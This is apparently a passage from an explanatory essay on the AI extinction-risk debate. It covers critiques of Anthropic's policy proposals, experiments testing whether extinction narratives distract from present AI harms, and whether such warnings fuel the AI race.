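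Sacks's criticism fits Anthropic better, because it has supported legislation. It first asked for changes that weakened a California bill, then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed a milder bill, which became the state's first law on frontier AI. But both measures largely spared small developers. The first targeted models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the second puts its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, he objected to its focus on the most expensive models, saying it overlooked the risks of smaller, specialised ones.

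Amodei's newer proposals could help Anthropic in other ways. A compulsory wait before using a much better model for research would tend to keep the leading company ahead. Companies could also abuse the antitrust exemption he wants, because competitors that restrict output together can charge customers more for less. The government could limit the exemption to work on safety and send officials to the companies' meetings.

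Amodei's proposals on China offer Anthropic the clearest commercial gain. He wants a crackdown on distillation, which Shultz calls "a commercial concern" rather than a threat to national security. It could be both, since a copied model takes customers from Anthropic and narrows the lead that Amodei wants to use for safety work. But a lawmaker can accept the case for testing dangerous models without accepting Amodei's China policy. A rule deserves more trust if it would still make sense had Anthropic's competitors proposed it, and independent testing meets that standard more easily than a crackdown on copying.

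### Attention to present harms

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has long argued that talk of extinction diverts attention from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased automated decisions that affect people's lives. Marcus similarly wrote in 2026 that "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that the fear of extinction reflects the priorities of wealthy countries, while misinformation has already done damage in places such as Kenya.

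In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

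Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that three or four would seem significant by chance alone, so the last column uses results corrected for the number of tests.

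| Rating | Experiment | Change | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
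| | Third | +0.11 | No |

Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment looks like distraction, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group of the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes too far. A participant can raise both ratings, but a senator with time for one hearing has to choose a subject, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. The experiments also measured answers given shortly after people read five headlines, so they can't show what months of news coverage would do. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes was more cautious, saying only that talk of distant dangers doesn't "automatically"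 make people less alert to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

Swoboda and colleagues cite some evidence from politicians' actions that extinction wasn't crowding out other concerns. In 2024, Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems in the same season that he vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. But these examples are two years old, and extinction got far more attention in September 2026. A better test would compare how many hearings and research grants went to present harms before and after Coxon's post.

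Some conflict between addressing present harms and preventing extinction is unavoidable. Swoboda and colleagues point out that removing biased material from training data might greatly reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent loss of control. Independent testing and a duty to report incidents help with both. Campaigners may also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs and mental health, whereas warnings of extinction haven't mobilised people for long. A campaign that won support for independent testing by talking about jobs could also reduce the risk of extinction.

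### Whether the warnings feed the race

A technology powerful enough to end humanity can also look worth getting first. As *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* points out, people who expect extinction largely agree with followers of the dominance doctrine about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether anyone can control it. A general who believes the warnings about AI's power but not those about control therefore has a reason to race.

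The history of the AI companies is the best evidence that people who fear careless developers end up adding competitors to the race. Seymour notes in Jacobin that OpenAI was founded in 2015 partly out of fear of dangerous AI, as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had bought. Amodei later left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which also presents itself as the careful company. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is now recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

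It is less clear that the warnings brought in the money. Marcus claims that whenever people shout that AI will kill everyone, "VCs toss in billions more". Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. The chatbot showed investors a product that people wanted and gave researchers a new reason to worry, so the money and the warnings could have grown together without either causing the other.

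The warnings account for even less of what governments do. Trump wants to win the race and says extinction won't happen, so fear of extinction can't be his reason for racing. Talk of Chinese dominance is a more plausible influence, and some of it comes from Amodei. Shultz thinks Amodei sounds as though he is "begging for an AI Cold War", because he would have the US slow down for no longer than its lead over China and implies, without evidence, that Chinese developers don't care about alignment.

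Yet Shultz also credits the same essay with getting Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis to talk to one another about safety, and he welcomes its plan for independent evaluators inside the companies. Without the warnings, the companies would still have competed for customers and investors, but with much less public pressure to slow down. People who give the warnings can at least avoid encouraging the race by making clear that the danger is losing control of AI, since a government has a reason to want a powerful weapon before its rival gets one, but no reason to hurry to build one that nobody can control.
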